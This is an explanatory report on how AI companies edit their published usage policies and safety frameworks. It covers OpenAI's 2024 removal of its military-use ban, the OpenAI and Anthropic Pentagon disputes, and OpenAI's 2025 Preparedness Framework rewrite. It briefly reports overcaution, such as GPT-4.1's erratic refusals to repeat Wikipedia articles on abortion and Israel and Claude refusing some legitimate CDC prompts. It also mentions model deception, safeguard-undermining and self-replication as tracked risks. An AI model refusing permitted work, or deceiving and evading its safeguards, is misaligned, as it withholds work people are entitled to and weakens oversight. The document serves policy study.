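# Notice periods and silent edits to AI companies' published policies

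## What do AI companies publish, and how would anyone know it had changed?

Companies that build large AI models publish rules on what customers may do with a model, how the model should behave, and what the company will do if a model turns out to be dangerous, for instance because it can help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all publish such documents. Most date from 2023 or later, and the companies wrote most of them voluntarily.

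AI companies can rewrite their published policies whenever they like. Several have removed a restriction, sometimes with a long public explanation and sometimes without announcing the change. A US government agency that wants to change a regulation generally has to publish the proposal, take public comments and answer them before the new rule applies. AI companies don't have to follow a comparable procedure. Whether they should, and whether it would have affected their past changes, depends first on what the documents are and whether outsiders can tell when one changes.

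### The documents

A usage policy is a company's published rules on what customers may do with its models. It binds customers, and the company can cut off those who break it. The company's staff write and amend the policy without a customer vote, and customers usually accept a new version by continuing to use the service.

A frontier safety framework instead binds the company, which publishes the dangerous capabilities it tests for in its most advanced ("frontier") models and what it will do if a model has them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation group METR, counted twelve companies with such a framework in December 2025. Nine of the twelve define capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require extra safeguards. Nine set conditions for holding back a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. In OpenAI's Preparedness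 Framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk.

All twelve frameworks allow for revision, and company insiders approve the changes. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes and the board approved them. At OpenAI, an internal body called SAG approves the threat models on which the thresholds are based. Each company also decides how binding its framework is. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, and *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (Duffy and Eadicicco, 2026) quotes the company's description of its new safety roadmap as public goals "rather than being hard commitments".

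A behaviour document, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, states how a company intends its models to behave. It guides the company's own trainers and puts no duties on customers. The staff in charge of model behaviour are the natural people to amend it, and they also speak for the company when it loosens its rules. When OpenAI launched image generation in GPT-4o with relaxed limits in March 2025, its head of model behaviour, Joanne Jang, explained the change. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Willison, 2025) reproduces her summary that OpenAI was moving from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a narrower focus on real-world harm.

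A compliance framework is a separate document that a company publishes to satisfy a statute or official code. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, which gives the document legal force, though the company still drafts and amends the text. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. OpenAI followed with a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an essay for the advocacy group the Midas Project, Gallagher objects that Anthropic's compliance document is much thinner than its voluntary one because it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. If that is right, a company with two documents can weaken its detailed voluntary promises without changing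 the document it is legally required to follow.

Some companies also keep web pages listing their voluntary commitments to governments, such as the pledges Anthropic made with the Biden administration in 2023. These pages only record promises made elsewhere, so a web editor can change the record without anyone at the company having decided to withdraw the promise.

### What makes an edit silent

People who complain that a company changed a policy "quietly" can mean several things, so it helps to ask whether the company announced the change, whether it did so before the change took effect, and whether someone who read only the announcement would know which duty had been removed.

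A hypothetical company's frontier safety framework includes this clause: "We will not release a model above our biological-weapons threshold until an outside laboratory has tested its safeguards." The company wants to change it to: "We will not release a model above our biological-weapons threshold until we have tested its safeguards, consulting outside experts where appropriate." Release would then no longer depend on testing by an outside laboratory. The company could make this change in at least four ways.

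| What the company does | Announced? | In advance? | Substance disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the text on June 1 and publishes nothing about it | No | No | No |
| Posts on May 1 that a shorter, more readable framework will apply from June 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Replaces the text on June 1 and on the same day posts a redline (a comparison marking every addition and deletion) | Yes | No | Yes |
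| Posts the redline on May 1, to take effect on June 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A silent edit is a substantive change that the company does not announce, or announces in words that do not disclose it. By that definition the first two rows are silent edits. The third is not, although nobody outside the company could object until the clause was gone. The second row matters most for anyone drafting a notice rule, because a company could satisfy a rule that required only advance notice by announcing a more readable document a month ahead, and readers would learn nothing about the laboratory. Much of the dispute over OpenAI's January 2024 removal of its ban on military use is about the third question.

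The definition also needs the word "substance". A material change alters what the company or its users are bound to do. No one expects a company to announce a new font or a corrected typo.

### How outsiders detect an edit

Edits can be detected with snapshots, which are made by a program that repeatedly visits a page and saves its text with the time of the visit. The Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public store of old web pages, takes them across the web at irregular intervals, and specialised trackers take them of chosen pages. Snapshots can show that a text changed between two visits, but not exactly when. Answering the second of the three questions requires a date, and if the nearest copies are six weeks apart, nobody outside the company can tell whether an announcement made between them came before or after the edit.

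Next, software compares successive copies by splitting each into sentences, lining them up and marking additions, deletions and rewording. The resulting redline is the most useful thing an outsider can have because it doesn't depend on the company's description of its own edit.

A person then has to decide whether the difference matters. The German research institute HIIG took this approach when it launched the Platform Governance Archive, a collection of social media policies. João Carlos Magalhães, a senior researcher at HIIG, considered the archive's greatest advance to be its combination of computational and manual curation with a text comparison tool. The archive is now based at the University of Bremen, and its staff write briefings on particular changes, including one on Anthropic's privacy policy. The commercial tracker behind ConductAtlas' *Policy Drift Analysis* sorts changes by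 severity instead. About seven months after it began monitoring OpenAI in March 2026, it listed six significant changes, two of them negative for consumers and four neutral. By default, it hid changes it had graded as low severity from visitors.

People can agree on what text a company deleted and still dispute whether the change was material. In early 2025 the Midas Project noticed that several of the 2023 commitments had disappeared from Anthropic's transparency hub, including pledges to share information about managing AI risks and to research bias and discrimination. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*, Anthropic appeared to have given no notice. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, answered that the edit "isn't a change in substance", as People of Color in Tech (2025) reported, and that Anthropic still followed the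 commitments and was working on a fix. Whether this was a silent edit in the strict sense depends on whether the commitments still held, which outsiders could learn only from Anthropic and not by comparing versions of the page.

### Two trackers

Watchtower is a public dashboard run by the Midas Project, which describes itself as an AI safety organisation that uses public advocacy to push companies towards stronger self-governance. The dashboard covers changes to companies' AI safety policies and what its staff regard as violations of them, with a written analysis of each case. Their advocacy gives the staff a reason to look harder than a neutral archivist would, but also a reason to describe an edit in the worst light, so their analyses are best read alongside the old and new versions of the policy.

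Open Terms Archive is free, open-source software that publicly stores every version of a digital service's terms. Groups of researchers or volunteers use it to build collections. According to Open Terms Archive's *Versions of terms from the GenAI collection*, readers can browse the versions, subscribe to alerts or download everything as a dataset. There have been two collections on generative AI. The law school clinic at Sciences Po started the first to study how services adapted to draft AI laws, and volunteers took it over when the research project ended. According to Open Terms Archive's *Generative AI Contrib*, it finished with 141 documents from 48 services, which a server in London checked twice a day from September 26, 2023 to December 1, 2025.

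The second collection, which Open Terms Archive's *Collections* lists as the GenAI Governance Archive, has run since November 11, 2025. Open Terms Archive says it covers 56 documents from 12 services. It again checks them twice a day, now from a server in Bremen, so most edits can be dated to within about twelve hours. But at least 36 of the 48 services in the old collection are missing from the new one. For changes AI companies made before late September 2023, researchers have to rely on the Wayback Machine and whatever copies people kept. HIIG's *The first open access repository of platform policies* similarly warned that its own archive was not necessarily complete, because platforms archive their own policies poorly, the Wayback Machine has limits and curators make mistakes.

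### Where detection fails

The most common failure is probably a harmless false alarm. ConductAtlas (2026) logged a change to OpenAI's web page about its Frontier Governance Framework between September 7 and September 9, 2026. Three of the page's eight sentences differed. The title was missing from the header, the word "Loading…" appeared next to a link, and the list of related articles had a new entry about research grants. ConductAtlas rightly graded the change as low severity and attributed it to formatting. But a tracker that follows hundreds of pages will collect many such records, and someone has to spend some attention on each.

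The same entry shows a worse problem, which is that the page ConductAtlas compared is only an introduction. The framework itself is a separate, linked document, so OpenAI could rewrite all of it without changing any of those eight sentences. Several companies publish their frameworks as PDFs, and a company can replace the file without changing the link. A tracker can catch such edits simply by downloading the file at each visit, extracting the text and comparing it with the previous version. But someone has to set the tracker up to do this before the edit, because the old file may be gone afterwards.

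Geography and bot defences also cause gaps. A server in Bremen receives the text a company shows to visitors from Germany, which could differ from the text shown to Americans. Some sites return an error message or a captcha to automated visitors, which leaves the tracker without a snapshot for that day.

A company can also change what a rule requires without changing its wording. Gallagher gives an example from February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as High in cybersecurity. On her reading, that classification should have triggered the Preparedness Framework's safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting on aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that also show long-range autonomy. Two outside commentators, Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, concluded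 that the wording was not ambiguous. A more blatant case came in August 2025, when xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that had scored 71.9%, on the grounds that the rule did not apply to coding models. Gallagher is a critic of both companies, but the dates and the score don't depend on her reading. A redline would not have caught either episode, because it only compares texts and these disputes were about what the text meant.

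Lastly, some documents have never been seen outside the companies. Sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish a frontier safety framework, and four more joined later. Twelve frameworks were out by December 2025, so at least eight of these companies had published none for a tracker to follow. Companies that do publish also keep some rules unpublished, including the detailed ones about which topics a model should decline to discuss.

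### Looking for policy changes in refusals

When rules are unpublished, outsiders can monitor the model's behavior instead. If a company tells its staff to treat a subject more cautiously, the model may start refusing requests about it, and anyone with access to the model can count the refusals. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system built on this idea.

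The researchers began with 421 topics, 401 from the Pew Research Center's list of research subjects and 20 from earlier research on censorship of the Chinese web. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia articles on these topics, used one fixed revision of each so that the text would not change, and had the articles translated into Chinese. About every two weeks, the system sent each article to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot with an instruction to repeat it. DeepSeek's model received both the original and translated articles. Every week, the system also sent the articles to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate filter that flags violent, sexual or otherwise harmful text. Software then counted refusals by looking for error codes and stock phrases of apology. Wikipedia is a sensible choice because a model has little obvious reason to refuse to repeat an encyclopedia article,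 so a refusal probably reflects how the company has set the model up to treat the subject.

Overall refusal rates ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1. OpenAI said GPT-5 would refuse less, so the drop from GPT-4.1 is some evidence that the method can detect a real change of policy. DeepSeek's model refused 30.9% of the articles on sensitive Chinese topics, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.

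Two shifts in refusal rates matched no announcement. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5 and the moderation endpoint showed no similar rise. In the first week of September, while Texas legislators were passing a bill against abortion medication, GPT-5 went from refusing none of the articles on abortion to refusing 20% of them. GPT-4.1 reached 30% shortly afterwards.

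These percentages rest on very few articles. The jump to 20% on GPT-5 came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", and the researchers had gathered about ten pages per topic, so the rise on Israel amounts to perhaps four articles. GPT-4.1 is also erratic. Over the whole period, it sometimes repeated and sometimes refused the same text for 173 articles. Most of its refusals cited the article's length, but it did not apply that reason consistently. For example, it refused the page "Persecution of Uyghurs in China", citing its length, but the researchers counted over 380 instances across the rounds in which it repeated a longer article.

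Dai and colleagues knew this, so they sent GPT-4.1 four of the articles 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated article on skilled workers. It explicitly refused "Abortion" 88 times and evaded the request the other 12 times. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, though it had not refused that article in the regular rounds. This rules out chance as the explanation for the refusals that day, and the researchers concluded that refusals about abortion probably did increase. The check is weaker evidence about the weeks before, when they made only one attempt per article in each round. They describe no such check for Israel, so that result is weaker. They don't claim to have shown that OpenAI changed a policy in either case, and an update made for some other reason could also have changed the refusals.

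The method is also getting harder to apply. Detecting GPT-5's refusals required an almost entirely new list of phrases, and newer models often offer a summary or leave a passage out instead of refusing outright, which a search for apologies will miss. When asked to repeat a text about Taiwan, DeepSeek's model instead wrote that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. A year of weekly runs would cost an estimated $11,180 to $14,300 in fees, and repeating the queries often enough to put error bars on every point could cost a hundred times as much.

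Refusals also reflect only some of a company's rules. A usage policy or behaviour document affects what a model will write, but a promise to have an outside laboratory test the safeguards, or to stop training at a threshold, governs decisions inside the company. The company could drop either promise without changing the model's answers.

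## What happened to OpenAI's ban on military use?

OpenAI's usage policy banned customers from using its models for "military and warfare" until January 10, 2024, when the company deleted those words while rewriting the whole page. In February 2026, it agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its models for all lawful purposes.

### The edit

The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* includes both versions of the rule. The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* has screenshots of the page before and after the change.

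| | Before January 10, 2024 | After |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | No "activity that has high risk of physical harm" | Do not "use our service to harm yourself or others" |
| Weapons | No "weapons development" | Do not "develop or use weapons" |
| Armed forces | No "military and warfare" | No mention |

The rewrite kept the ban on weapons and slightly widened it. The old list mentioned only developing weapons, while the new one also mentions using them. But the rewrite removed the only words in the rule that referred to armed forces. It also added a sentence, quoted in The Independent's *OpenAI: ChatGPT company quietly softens ban on using AI for military*, that gives customers "the flexibility to use our services as you see fit" if they obey the law and harm nobody.

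The changelog on OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) has this entry for January 10, 2024: "We've updated our Usage Policies to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance." OpenAI thus announced a rewrite without saying that it had removed the military ban, which makes the removal a silent edit. The Intercept and The Independent both called the change unannounced, which isn't quite right given the changelog entry. Neither outlet mentions any notice before January 10.

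OpenAI has since given earlier warning of at least one update. The changelog in a copy of the policy page printed on October 3, 2025 already listed a change dated October 29, so readers had at least 26 days' notice. The entry described the change as "a universal set of policies across OpenAI products and services", which again gives little idea of which rules changed.

The Intercept published its story on January 12, 2024, two days after the edit. OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix told the outlet that the company had wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply, now that everyday users could build their own versions of ChatGPT. He declined to say whether the ban on harm covered all military use, but wrote that the military could not use the technology to develop or use weapons, injure people, destroy property or breach the security of computer systems.

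Felix sent another statement after publication, which The Intercept had added to its article by January 16. He wrote that OpenAI wanted to pursue certain "national security use cases that align with our mission", such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The update was meant to provide clarity "and the ability to have these discussions". OpenAI gave this reason within six days of the edit, but had left it out of the changelog.

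### Was the old rule unclear?

Verdict printed a fuller version of OpenAI's explanation. The company was already working with DARPA on tools to secure open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on, and it "was not clear" whether the old policy's ban on "military" use allowed such work.

The old text partly supports this. It listed "military and warfare" among activities with a high risk of physical harm. A reader could take that to mean that OpenAI considered all military work dangerous and banned it, or that it banned only military work that could get someone hurt. Fixing security holes in public software for a Pentagon agency would break the rule on the first reading but not the second, so OpenAI's staff could reasonably have wanted to clarify the rule.

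Instead of deleting the explicit ban on military use, OpenAI could have added an exception for defensive cybersecurity or limited the ban to combat and preparations for combat. The deletion also removed the explicit ban on every other military activity that involves no weapon. The new rule was also unclear, since OpenAI's spokesperson wouldn't say how much military use it covered.

If the DARPA work began before January 10, OpenAI may have been doing something that its own policy, read broadly, barred customers from doing. The Intercept described the tools as planned, so it's uncertain whether the work began before the policy changed.

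### What the critics said

Heidy Khlaaf, an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, had co-written a 2022 paper with OpenAI researchers that flagged the risks of military use. She told The Intercept that the old policy clearly ruled out military work, while the new one emphasised flexibility and compliance with the law. Much of what armies do is lawful, so a test of legality would allow most of it. The new page does contain the sentence on flexibility, but Khlaaf's summary omits the page's other condition, that customers harm nobody. Taken literally, that condition bars an army from using ChatGPT to help kill anyone, even lawfully. Her objection is stronger for military work further from the fighting.

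Lucy Suchman, an emerita professor at Lancaster University who has studied AI since the 1970s, focused on that kind of work. She thought the change from "military and warfare" to "weapons" left room for OpenAI to support "operational infrastructures" as long as it stayed out of weapons development, narrowly defined. The wording of the two policies supports her reading. If an air force wanted a model to schedule fuel deliveries for its bombers, this would fairly plainly have been a military activity under the old policy. Under the new one, the air force could reply that it is neither developing nor using a weapon, and that delivering fuel injures nobody. Suchman thought it disingenuous to separate a weapon from the systems around it, but the new wording doesn't prevent a company from doing so.

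Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, found the remaining language vague and questioned how OpenAI would enforce it. The Intercept had already reported in 2023 that OpenAI was unwilling to say whether it would enforce the old ban on "military and warfare", amid growing interest from the Pentagon and US intelligence agencies. When OpenAI removed the ban, the outlet's review of custom ChatGPT bots suggested that US military personnel were already using the technology to speed up paperwork. The edit was material because it removed a restriction on customers, but it is much harder to say how many of them changed their behaviour afterwards.

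### The 2026 agreement

OpenAI's later dealings with the Pentagon depended on a contract. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), dated February 28, the company announced that it had agreed the day before to deploy its models in classified environments. It wrote that it had previously held back from classified work because it didn't think its safeguards were ready.

OpenAI listed three red lines: its system may not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. It also published some of the contract's clauses, which are looser than the red lines. They let the Department use the system for all lawful purposes. The system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so this limit depends partly on the Department's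 own policy.

OpenAI responds that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they stood at the time, so a later change would not loosen it. The published clauses give a date for the Department's directive on autonomous weapons, January 25, 2023, but none states outright that later versions don't count. OpenAI may have been relying on unpublished clauses, which outsiders can't check.

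OpenAI also pointed to safeguards beyond the wording. It runs the models in the cloud behind its own safety filters, and its own security-cleared engineers work with the Department. It argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device itself, which the agreement doesn't provide for. These safeguards are more substantial than a line in a usage policy because OpenAI keeps some ability to detect and block misuse, but they don't help much with lawful military uses that OpenAI has agreed to allow.

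Those uses now appear to include some that the company ruled out in 2024. Felix said that year that nobody, including the military, could use OpenAI's technology to develop or use weapons. No clause that OpenAI published in 2026 contains such a general ban, and one sets testing requirements for AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. OpenAI's public usage policy may still apply to the Department in some form, but the company's account of the deal doesn't make this clear.

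On March 2, OpenAI announced additional wording on surveillance. The original clause had barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Under the addition, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", and the Department accepts that this rules out deliberately tracking them with commercially purchased personal data. The limit on bought data matters because an agency can buy a person's location history from a data broker without collecting it directly.

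The new clauses still have gaps. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could allow surveillance that the Department regards as incidental to another purpose, and the whole restriction applies "consistent with applicable laws". According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, sceptics thought the amended agreement was vague enough to allow domestic surveillance. OpenAI also said it had been assured that the Department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use its services without a new agreement, but neither of the two clauses it quoted contains that assurance.

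OpenAI said the amendment was meant to make its principles "as clear as possible", much as it had explained the 2024 edit, and did not attribute it to criticism. This time it chose to publish the added text, so readers could judge the change. Neither the agreement nor the amendment required an edit to the usage policy, so someone monitoring only that page could have missed both.

### Anthropic's separate rules for the Pentagon

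Anthropic's dispute with the Department shows that a public usage policy may reveal little about military use. The facts come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which describes them as undisputed except where noted.

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. The companies that supply Claude to the Department agreed to a different usage policy from the commercial one. By January 2026 this policy had fewer restrictions and permitted offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

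The court called this policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and couldn't directly see what the Department did with the model. The commercial version of Claude, by contrast, has safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. In 2025 the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix this. Claude Gov had only a limited monitor, which scored prompts for risk but couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores.

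In the fall of 2025, the Department and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment on the Department's GenAI.mil platform. The Department told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

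The Department had already made its position a general rule on January 9, 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. An appeals court order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes his demand for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". An AI company could keep such constraints in its published policy, but it would have to give them up in the contract to win the Department's business.

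Amodei and a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, emailed each other draft contract language from December to early March. On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from defence contracts as a threat to national security. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology shortly before the deadline, and OpenAI reached its own agreement the same day.

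Outsiders have had trouble comparing the companies' terms. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* quotes Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, as saying that OpenAI and xAI had accepted the same "compromise that Anthropic was offered, and rejected". OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. Both statements could be true, since the compromise offered to Anthropic in 2026 may have differed from its original contract. Checking them would require comparing the complete agreements.

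The argument concerned two prohibitions in Anthropic's contract with one customer, not the usage policy it applies to ordinary customers or the safety policy it loosened that same month. OpenAI's 2024 page had seemed to give a single answer on whether armies could use its models. By 2026, the answer depended on what each company had negotiated with the Pentagon, and a notice requirement covering only public policies would not have applied to those terms.

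### Where the litigation stands

The government designated Anthropic under two statutes, and the company challenged the designations in separate courts. It won in California, where Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27, 2026, that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it due process. She also found that the company didn't meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. Her ruling permanently blocked that designation, as MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reported.

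The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused in April to suspend the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and upheld it on September 25 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks that the Department considered authorised. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but held that the definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

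The two courts also gave different weight to Anthropic's control over the model. Lin stressed that the company had no access to Claude once the government had deployed it. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the D.C. Circuit found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply altered updates. Any company that trains and updates a model has that much control, but Anthropic differed in having an unresolved dispute over restrictions.

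Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her reading, the statute does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a risk that justifies a blacklisting, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. If the majority's view stands, a company that openly insists on limits may lose more than the contract under negotiation, because other defence contractors can't use its products in their work for the Department. That gives AI companies a strong reason to accept "all lawful uses".

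Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon wouldn't have to accept its restrictions. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor, and she objected only to the punishment that went beyond that choice. For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but the D.C. Circuit's decision doesn't exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

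On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

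## How did persuasion leave OpenAI's Preparedness Framework?

From December 2023, OpenAI treated persuasion as one of four catastrophic risks that could stop it from releasing a model. It removed persuasion from that list on April 15, 2025. Unlike the deletion of the military ban, this change was openly announced, in a blog post and in a list of changes at the back of the new document. But both left out at least three other changes that loosened the framework.

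### The two versions

The first version was OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). The second, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), replaced most of its central rules.

| | December 18, 2023 | April 15, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked risks | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
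| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
| Condition for release | Risk of "medium" or below once safeguards are in place | For High models, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Condition for further development | Risk of "high" or below once safeguards are in place | For Critical models, sufficient safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
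| Outside checks | Independent third parties audit the results | Third parties test a model if OpenAI thinks it warranted |

In 2023, OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human effort, such as a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast, but that a model could produce it at almost no cost. OpenAI rated a model "medium" if its output was about as persuasive as typical human writing, such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper. A "high" model would match a "country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections. A "critical" model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest.

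To apply the release rule, OpenAI's staff were to test a model without safeguards, add the safeguards and run the same tests again. If the model scored "high" on persuasion the first time, OpenAI could release it only if the safeguards lowered the score to "medium". Limiting access to trusted customers could count as a safeguard.

Under version 2, OpenAI rates a model's capabilities and assesses its safeguards separately. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a panel of OpenAI staff, judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, published in Fortune, contrasted this with an earlier promise not to release any model above "medium risk". This contrast overstates the change, because the old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards. Both versions allowed OpenAI to release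 a model with dangerous capabilities if its safeguards reduced the risk enough.

The two versions differ more in how OpenAI decides what is safe enough. Zach Stein-Perlman, who compared them in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, thought the old method was badly flawed. A model that refuses questions about pathogens will do well when the tests are repeated, even if users can get round the refusals by rewording their prompts. Version 2 lets OpenAI look at such weaknesses directly. But the old test, though cruder, had a stated pass mark, and Stein-Perlman objected that the new wording, "sufficiently minimize", doesn't specify how much assurance is enough.

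### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

Version 2 introduced five criteria for tracking a risk. The harm has to be plausible, measurable, severe, newly made possible by AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It concluded that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and referred to the definition of severe harm, but didn't explain which criteria they failed. It added that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions.

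OpenAI wrote in its announcement the same day, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), that it would handle persuasion through the Model Spec (its document on model behaviour), its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse, including influence operations. Unlike the old framework, none of these measures obliges OpenAI to hold back a model because it is too persuasive.

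Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI would stop assessing models for the risk of persuasion before release. That may overstate the change, since OpenAI wrote that it would continue to study models' persuasive capabilities. OpenAI could still run the same tests, but the framework no longer requires them or attaches any consequence to the results.

OpenAI's reasoning works fairly well for the lower levels of the old scale, since a model that writes decent op-eds at almost no cost could do a lot of political damage without killing thousands of people. The reasoning works less well for the top level, "critical". In 2023, OpenAI described a model at that level as "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states", which could presumably cause severe harm under the new definition too. Zvi Mowshowitz compared OpenAI's explanation with this threshold in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and found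 the explanation entirely unpersuasive.

An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Goldman and Kahn defended the decision, saying that persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer danger than help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. But version 2 also created "research categories", partly for dangers that OpenAI couldn't yet measure rigorously. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats there, and could have done the same with persuasion. It didn't explain why it removed persuasion altogether.

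Other critics disliked the standard itself. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion may be extremely dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and people living under authoritarian governments. Much of that harm would fall on one person at a time and might never meet a threshold of thousands of deaths, so her objection seems to be to using such a threshold for persuasion rather than to how OpenAI applied it. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the downgrade a mistake because language models are becoming more persuasive.

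Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI was right to drop persuasion, but was somewhat worried about manipulation and deception. The old category had covered both, because it included OpenAI's tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information). In version 2, deception appears under a research category on models that undermine their own safeguards, and social engineering appears under one on long-range autonomy. Research categories have no High or Critical thresholds.

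The same is true of autonomous replication, a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help. Goldman and Kahn reported that some experts praised OpenAI for emphasizing this threat more. Version 2 discusses it at more length, but in 2023 the ability to "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" was enough to make a model "critical". OpenAI has since said only that it might make autonomous replication a tracked category again.

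### The clause about rivals

Version 2 also allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must then meet these conditions:

- It assesses that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It will "publicly acknowledge that we are making the adjustment".
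- It keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to validate this.

The argument for the clause is that strict safeguards do less good once attackers can use a rival's unprotected model instead. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 out of 100 attempts to get help with a weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model that stops only 50. OpenAI could lower its own figure to 60 and still be more protective than the rival. The third condition therefore permits a very large reduction, and the first has to be the main limit. But the first depends on OpenAI's own assessment, made while it would be losing customers to a less cautious competitor.

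Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Goldman and Kahn that the clause signalled a coming race to the bottom and that competitive pressure, not safety, drove the company's decisions. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said the race was already speeding up. Stein-Perlman viewed the clause more favourably. He didn't trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rivals, but he preferred a company that had promised to disclose when it lowered its standards over one that had promised nothing. He also thought the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate.

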